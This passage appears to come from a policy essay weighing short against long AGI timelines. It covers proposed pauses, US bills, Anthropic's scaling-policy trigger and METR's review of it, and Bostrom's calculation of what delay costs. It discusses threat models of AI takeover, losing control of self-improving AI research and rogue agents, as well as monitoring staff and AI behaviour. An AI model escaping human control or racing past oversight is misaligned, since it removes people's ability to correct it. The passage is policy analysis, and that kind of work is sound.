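|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delay to superintelligence is longer than the wait because each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the lost time adds up. The delay is still short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but a 126-day delay is about a third of a year. If the delay grows in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would take a wait of nearly six months. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which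 no law could achieve in time.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei set the pace. He agrees that the race between companies is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning it and thinks the industry shouldn't police itself. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly less than two weeks before Amodei announced the delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A company with public shareholders may find the second six-week delay harder to justify than the first. That is a good argument for Amodei's own view that governments should make the rules binding.

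On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow", Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. A week later, according to Sanders, Altman said he wanted limits on "how fast and how far" AI may go in improving itself, because his confidence that a company could let this process run freely without harming people was "not super-high".

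In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls OpenAI's statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because the company also says developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability. But a limit that rises with "confidence" can't restrain anyone until someone decides how much confidence is enough. Downes says OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Perplexity is easy to measure, but it is not obvious at what perplexity an AI could outwit a government.

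### If AGI is decades away

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead of almost all of these measures. They think society should become better at limiting damage and recovering from it, whatever the cause.

They give the example of phishing, in which criminals use convincing emails to steal passwords. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or let criminals through. Email filters and better login systems work against both human and AI fraudsters. The same approach includes finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do, protecting whistleblowers, collecting reports of accidents, and hiring more technical experts in government. Existing regulators would handle most AI products, so medical device regulators would judge medical AI and car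 regulators would judge self-driving cars.

They would also keep people in charge of important decisions, including those about AI research. They consider this policy realistic because they think AI spreads slowly enough for laws and professional standards to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to emergency measures mainly because such measures concentrate power. If governments allow only a few licensed companies to build strong AI, those companies gain control over a technology that everyone needs. Society also becomes more fragile, because thousands of products may depend on one model and share its flaws. Enforcing the restrictions gets harder each year as computing gets cheaper, so governments would need increasingly intrusive powers. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, since inequality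 and unaccountable power would be among its main dangers.

This objection applies strongly to Plan A, which aims to spread power among more companies and countries but would first give two governments control over nearly all the world's AI chips. A fair reply is that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might leave one company with more power than any licensing system would. Which danger is greater depends largely on timing. New competitors have plenty of time to appear if AI takes thirty years to transform the economy, but they may have only months if one company automates its research in 2027.

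Resilience also has a limit. A country can recover from a wave of fraud, and probably from a large cyberattack, but not from permanently losing control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is too unlikely to base policy on. Someone who shares Christiano's estimate of a 10% risk of an AI takeover within a year can't accept that, even if they support resilience measures such as better email filters.

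### When "long" became short

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, thinks the usual contrast between short and long timelines is misleading. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), she pointed out that people once called a forecast of AGI within ten or twenty years short, but by 2025 cautious people were giving that forecast and others were calling it long. She argued that AGI in the 2030s would still be an extraordinary event, and that ten years is not much time to develop technical safety methods, build competent institutions or negotiate treaties.

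Even Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is only thirteen years away. LEAP's experts have a later median of 2050, but their forecasts still imply about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039.

Toner's argument has less force against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect institutions to have decades to adapt after the technology exists. But they too want governments to hire experts and collect better evidence, which takes years. She argues that a long forecast gives people time to do this work carefully and doesn't justify delaying it.

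### Will the laws arrive in time?

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow-moving political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. American AI law shows how serious this slowness could be. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

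One proposal is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

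*Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act that month, most of its measures would start in July 2028. The table compares this date, and the dates of some other measures, with three forecasts. It assumes that work on all the measures begins in January 2027. The SAR forecast is for some time in 2027, so the table uses the end of that year. For the other two forecasts, it uses the start of 2040 and the start of 2050.

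| Measure | Time needed | Ready by | SAR in 2027 | Full automation in 2040 | AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the SAFE AI Act | 18 months | July 2028 | 6 months late | 11.5 years early | 21.5 years early |
| Plan A's monitoring technology | 1 to 2 years | January 2028 to January 2029 | Up to a year late | 11 to 12 years early | 21 to 22 years early |
| A treaty at the speed of New START | 22 months | November 2028 | 10 months late | 11 years early | 21 years early |
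| A treaty at the speed of the Chemical Weapons Convention | 17 years | About 2044 | 16 years late | 4 years late | 6 years early |

Toner is right to worry about a ten-year forecast, because arms treaties can take longer than that. America and Russia negotiated New START and brought it into force between April 2009 and February 2011, but they had already been inspecting each other's missiles for years. The Chemical Weapons Convention took about twelve years to negotiate and almost five more to come into force. An AI treaty would have to cover a new technology and need new inspection methods, so it could easily take closer to that long. If it did, and full automation arrived in 2040, negotiations should have started in about 2023.

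January is also an optimistic date for the SAFE AI Act. If Congress takes until the end of 2027 to pass it, most measures will start in the middle of 2029. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research in 2027, at least eighteen months earlier. The extra year hardly matters to people who expect AGI in 2050, and they might prefer a slower law if it gives the regulator time to hire good people and test its methods.

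Requiring approval before release does little about a model that its developer uses only for its own research, which is where forecasters with short timelines expect the danger to begin. Amodei would also let the government block internal training and use. Altman said that limits on automated research seemed more important to him than a promise to give the public each model before OpenAI used it for such research.

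If AI takes over AI research in 2027, the only measures that can take effect in time are those that companies adopt voluntarily or presidents order under existing law. Short timelines therefore force people to rely on the discretion of a few powerful individuals, which is what Karpf, Narayanan and Kapoor dislike about them. The AI Futures Project partly agrees with these critics. Lifland admits that letting governments block models will lead to disputed decisions, because nobody can yet measure the risks well, but he thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

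### What both camps can support

The two camps agree on more than one might expect from their forecasts. Patel expected a debate when Kokotajlo and Erdil met to discuss what should happen next, and was surprised by how much they agreed on. Both think society needs a sensible plan for AI now, although Erdil doubts that an intelligence explosion will come before 2029. Both think America should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence safe will need a global treaty.

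Placing independent evaluators inside AI companies is probably the easiest measure for everyone to accept. Amodei wants the law to require it, and the AI Futures Project supports this, along with compulsory risk assessments and outside testing. Anthropic has already started working with some evaluators. If timelines are short, evaluators could warn the government that an intelligence explosion has begun. If timelines are long, they would supply the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers lack. The burden is small in either case, though evaluators need enough independence to publish bad news.

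Better computer security has a similarly broad appeal. Christiano wants it to stop China from stealing a superintelligence, but it also stops ordinary criminals from stealing medical records. Reporting accidents is useful whether the next one involves a swarm of rogue agents or a faulty diagnosis. According to Amodei, the White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline falls far short of Plan A, but diplomats who have used one for ten years will be better placed to negotiate a treaty.

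Liability should also appeal to both sides. Amodei says that complying with new AI laws shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits, and that federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees, but adds that liability isn't enough on its own. This is especially true of extreme risks, because a company that caused a trillion dollars of damage couldn't pay for it, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to hear the case.

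Amodei and Narayanan both see reasons to keep people involved in AI research. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for AI to build its successor, and for that successor to build another, with no human intervention or understanding. Narayanan thinks people notice mistakes that AI misses. If he is right, a rule requiring human supervision would slow companies very little, since research without people would go badly anyway. If the AI Futures Project is right, the rule would slow them a great deal, which is the reason for having it. The rule would be most needed in that case, but companies would also be most likely to resist it.

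Other measures make sense only on short timelines. If AGI is due in 2050, pausing research in 2027 would be very hard to defend, because patients would wait longer for new medicines and researchers would learn little from the delay. Moving almost every AI chip into jointly inspected data centres would also be a huge intrusion for little benefit. Alexander accepts this, writing that if AI brings only a few modest innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything".

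Long timelines can justify policies that would look reckless on short ones. Governments could let each profession work out its own rules over ten years, and learn from accidents which products need stricter regulation. They could also let companies publish the weights of strong models, so that no small group controls the technology. Governments can lift a pause, but they can't reverse publication once thousands of people have copied a model.

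## How should policy be made while the date is unknown?

Governments have to choose among these measures before anyone knows which forecasters are right. They could prepare too late and still be hiring inspectors when AGI arrives, or act too early and impose costly restrictions before they are needed.

### The two mistakes

Making policy too late could do permanent damage. People might lose control of AI, or a company or a few officials might use it to seize power that nobody could take back. Sarma and colleagues add less permanent harms, such as safety failures in high-stakes work and rushed, confused regulation. These harms are easy to picture, and everyone would know whom to blame.

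The harms of acting early are harder to see. Patients wait longer for new treatments. Strict rules favour big companies, which can afford to comply and may then fight to keep the rules. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials easily give too little weight to innovations that researchers never pursued, because nobody can count them. They also warn that anyone who points to a bad enough catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution.

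Acting early can also backfire. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists more than a dozen ways that a pause could do so. If governments pause too soon and see no benefit, they may lose credibility, and people may refuse a second pause when it would help. A pause that exempts national security could push AI work into the military, where fewer outsiders can watch it. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ends. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban.

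One reason to lean towards acting early is that a government can repeal a bad law, however slowly, but can't undo a takeover. That doesn't show which early measures would do more good than harm.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within three years, a 50% chance of arriving in the fifteen years after that, and a 25% chance of arriving later. Spread evenly within the first two periods, these chances are about 8.3% a year for three years, then 3.3% a year for fifteen. The government also expects AGI to do $1 trillion of damage that good preparation would prevent.

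The government is considering an inspectorate for AI companies, which would take three years to build and cost $2 billion a year. It could also order a one-year pause in AI development, which could start within months but would cost $500 billion in forgone benefits. Either measure would prevent all the damage if it came in time. The pause would have to fall in the last year before AGI, when researchers could learn the most from a pause.

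If work on the inspectorate starts now, it will be ready before AGI in 75% of cases. If work starts in three years, it will also be too late if AGI arrives in years four to six, which is another 10% of cases. Starting now is therefore worth $100 billion on average, for $6 billion of extra spending.

The argument for starting to build the inspectorate in 2027 depends on the 10% chance that AGI arrives three to six years later. The 25% chance of AGI within the first three years doesn't strengthen it, because the inspectorate wouldn't be ready in time. So even someone who thinks AGI is impossible before 2030 could have a good reason to start in 2027.

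Pausing now helps only if AGI would otherwise arrive within a year. The chance of that is 8.3%, so the pause has an expected benefit of $83 billion and costs $500 billion. It becomes worthwhile only when the chance of AGI in the coming year passes 50%, so the government would do better to wait for a warning.

A government may not be able to act on a warning, though, if it needs a year to pass a law first. Suppose that in 60% of cases a warning comes early enough for a pause under an existing law but too late to pass a new one. A law passed now would then be useful in 15% of cases during the first three years (25% × 60%). Each use would save $1 trillion and cost $500 billion, a net gain of $500 billion, so the law is worth $75 billion on average.

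| Decision now | Extra cost | When it helps | Chance | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the inspectorate now instead of in three years | $6 billion | AGI in years 4–6 | 10% | $100 billion |
| Pass a law that allows a pause | $1 billion | AGI in years 1–3, after a warning | 15% | $75 billion |
| Pause for a year immediately | $500 billion | AGI in year 1 | 8.3% | $83 billion |

The law is worthwhile only if the warnings are reliable. A 15% chance of one false alarm causing a year-long pause would cancel the law's entire benefit.

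The conclusion about the immediate pause depends heavily on the assumed $1 trillion in damage. If AGI would do more than $6 trillion of preventable damage, pausing immediately is worth the cost even at 8.3%. Anyone who fears that AI will kill everyone would put the damage far higher, so people who agree on every date in this example can still disagree about the pause.

### Triggers instead of dates

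A government or company can avoid betting on a date by deciding in advance what it will do when AI reaches a certain capability. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make planners abandon their long-timeline assumptions: AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

The first sign may be close, since GPT-6 Astra can already finish tasks that take a person about a week. The second is harder to judge. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October, but that amounts to much less than 46% of AI research.

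Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, contains a more detailed trigger. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also do so if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. For this second test, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

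Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

METR's judgement that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold was a close call. It calculated that one indicator in the private version of the company's August report implied a factor of 1.97, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold. METR also agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The threshold is an early warning, so a company can cross it before its models become very dangerous.

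The dispute peaked in November. On the 2nd, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. On the 6th, after reading METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed it. On the 9th, Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain but didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. The next day it amended its share prospectus to say that the company had met the threshold (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

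Anthropic's last two statements can both be true, because one was about a single model and the other was about the company's overall rate of progress. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, while Cotra based hers on progress that METR had already measured. Counting expected progress makes sense for an early warning, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind them is finished. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectations; Zinner notes that METR could not publish the forecasts it saw for future models, and that Anthropic hasn't said which models it means or how much faster it expects them to make its research.

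Tadepalli argues that extra chips caused much of the acceleration, but that doesn't settle the question. Anthropic requires only that a large contribution from automation be plausible, and somewhat less than half could still count as substantial. The choice of baseline is a better reason for doubt. METR compared the past year with the average pace since March 2024, a period that included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. That average is easier to double than the fastest pace the company had sustained.

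### What makes a trigger work?

A trigger needs a reliable measurement, and staff surveys have been a poor one. In May, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR thought the models were safe, but said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the company's evidence. The measurement also has to be quick. METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it covered. At double the old pace, Anthropic would have made over seven months' worth of progress in that time.

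Outsiders also need enough access to check the company's judgement. METR had unusually good access, but Anthropic controlled what it could publish. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. This problem will probably get worse as AI research speeds up, because evidence of a dangerous acceleration may also show rivals how to achieve one. A government inspector with full access and a duty to keep trade secrets would solve part of the problem.

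The last requirement is a response agreed beforehand. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or AI. It also plans ambitious security research, tests of its models' alignment, and outside reviews of its risk reports. It had launched the security projects by April. Starting early is right, because some measures take years to build and there would be no time to build them after a trigger is reached.

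None of these plans requires a pause. Anthropic does promise to delay development if it has a model beyond the threshold and can't make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this promise may never take effect.

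Until February 2026, Anthropic had pledged to stop training any model that passed a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company now argues that if one developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That worry is reasonable, but it also means the old pledge would have failed during a race between developers, when it was most needed.

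Critics saw the change as a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes it as abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the change partly by arguing that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its rules, and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. This answers the charge of bad faith fairly well, but it also confirms that a company can't bind itself with a rule it is free to rewrite. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, although some of the changes were small.

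In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that any leading company that crosses its threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, what a company does will depend mostly on its judgement at the time rather than on the threshold. A law could make the threshold harder to change, but lawmakers would have to define the capability clearly enough for a court to apply the definition.

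Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic "trip wires" for a similar reason. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think people can't specify thresholds well in advance and will argue at the time about what the thresholds mean, so governments should use them to prompt a fresh assessment, not a fixed response. This avoids expensive false alarms, but a government that has agreed only to reassess may not finish in time to act. A middle course would be a small, easily reversed automatic response, such as sending in more inspectors or delaying the next large training run by a few weeks.

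### Plans for both dates

In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues advised planners to treat AGI forecasts the way military planners treat a possible war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. AI models drafted most of the paper, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

Sarma and colleagues separate measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives from those that make sense only for certain dates. The first group includes technical experts in government, independent testing of AI and forums for international talks. The second includes aggressive safety requirements, which assume short timelines, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs, which assumes long ones. They want officials to state such assumptions openly, so that it is clear which policies to revisit when forecasts change.

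They also tie the timing of each policy to different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in a laboratory, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. These measures should assume the shorter plausible timelines. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts, since programmes take years to mature and are expensive to stop and restart. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses and falling wages, but governments need years to set up retraining and better unemployment insurance, so they have to start that work before the losses appear.

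This advice is sensible if AGI is several years away, but weaker if it arrives in 2027. Sarma and colleagues call the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 "of limited operational consequence", yet a law passed in early 2027 that takes 18 months to implement would be ready well before 2030 but too late for AGI in 2027. They concede that many of their preparations may not be ready in time on the shortest timelines, and conclude that governments should start immediately with whatever they can do fastest.

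Mowshowitz demands more, since he wants a plan to work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. The AI Futures Project's Plan A alone would not work in 2027, because its monitoring technology would probably not be ready. A one-year emergency pause would fail in the later case if it used up public support in 2027 and AGI was not due until 2035.

A government could come closer to passing the test by putting evaluators inside the companies now, enacting a law that allows a pause, and starting to build an inspectorate. If the emergency powers expired unless lawmakers extended them, a false alarm would be less likely to leave permanent restrictions.

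Even this might not satisfy Mowshowitz, who says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. His test is therefore more useful as an argument for slowing down than as a way to choose between plans. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence in 2027 at one in a thousand will find the test too demanding, since hardly any policy works well in every unlikely case.

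### What does waiting cost people alive now?

Bostrom thinks most arguments for delay leave out the people who will die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His calculation is "person-affecting", which means it counts only the interests of people who already exist.

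He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If building superintelligence immediately has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

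(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33% (1 − 40/60). The size of the gain matters much more than how quickly it comes. Even if everyone had to wait twenty years after AGI for rejuvenation treatments, perhaps because of slow trials, the limit would still be about 95%.

This doesn't mean people should accept a 97% risk if they can wait for a safer version. Each year of delay makes AI safer, but some people die in the meantime, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk enough to make up for those deaths. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. Both very fast and very slow progress in safety favour an early launch, because fast progress soon removes most of the danger and slow progress makes waiting nearly useless.

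He also expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and have it help them. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. Ideally, the pause would be shorter if the system keeps passing safety tests and longer if it keeps failing. But the tests he imagines are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would still pass four times out of five.

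The most basic objection is that the calculation gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if they count, even a small reduction in the risk can justify a very long delay. He left them out of this calculation deliberately, and wrote in the discussion of his paper that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still calls the paper's case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A defender could answer that governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. But many people alive today want humanity to continue after them, and the calculation leaves out that wish too.

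Averages also don't account for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth less than the one before. In the simplest version, *L* more years of life have a value of *L* to the power 1 − γ, where a higher γ means more caution. With his γ of 0.26, the highest acceptable risk of death falls only from 97% to 93%. If γ were 0.9, it would fall to 30%, so the 97% figure depends on people placing a high value on even their thousandth year.

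Bostrom's death rate also overstates the harm of short delays. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years implies that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The rate is lower because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. The table shows the difference this makes in a simplified version of his model, which starts with a 20% risk of catastrophe and ignores any preference for earlier benefits.

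| Yearly cut in the remaining AI risk | Best wait if 2.5% of people die each year | Best wait if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | About 9 years |
| 30% | 3 years | 6 years |
| 90% | 1 year | 2 years |

With the lower death rate, his argument supports much longer delays, and it easily supports short ones. A 126-day delay, the estimated effect of Amodei's proposed waiting period, would lead to at most about 21 million deaths, assuming superintelligence could have saved everyone who died in that time. That is a terrible number, but it is about a quarter of one per cent of the world's population. If the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point, it would save more people than died because of it.

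The case for hurrying would also be weaker if medicine could extend lives without AGI. Bostrom calculates that if medicine were going to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, people would lose no more by waiting fifty years for safer AI than they now lose by waiting ten. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is decades away, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

The pause after AGI may be the hardest part of Bostrom's advice to follow. A company that had raced to AGI would have to stop just when continuing promised the most money and power, with rivals close behind. It might also see no clear moment to stop, because it could be using the new AI for its own research before releasing anything. Bostrom accepts that there may be no single launch, and that his calculation doesn't by itself justify any particular policy. If companies go fast until AGI and then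 can't pause, they will have given up earlier safety research without getting the later pause in return.
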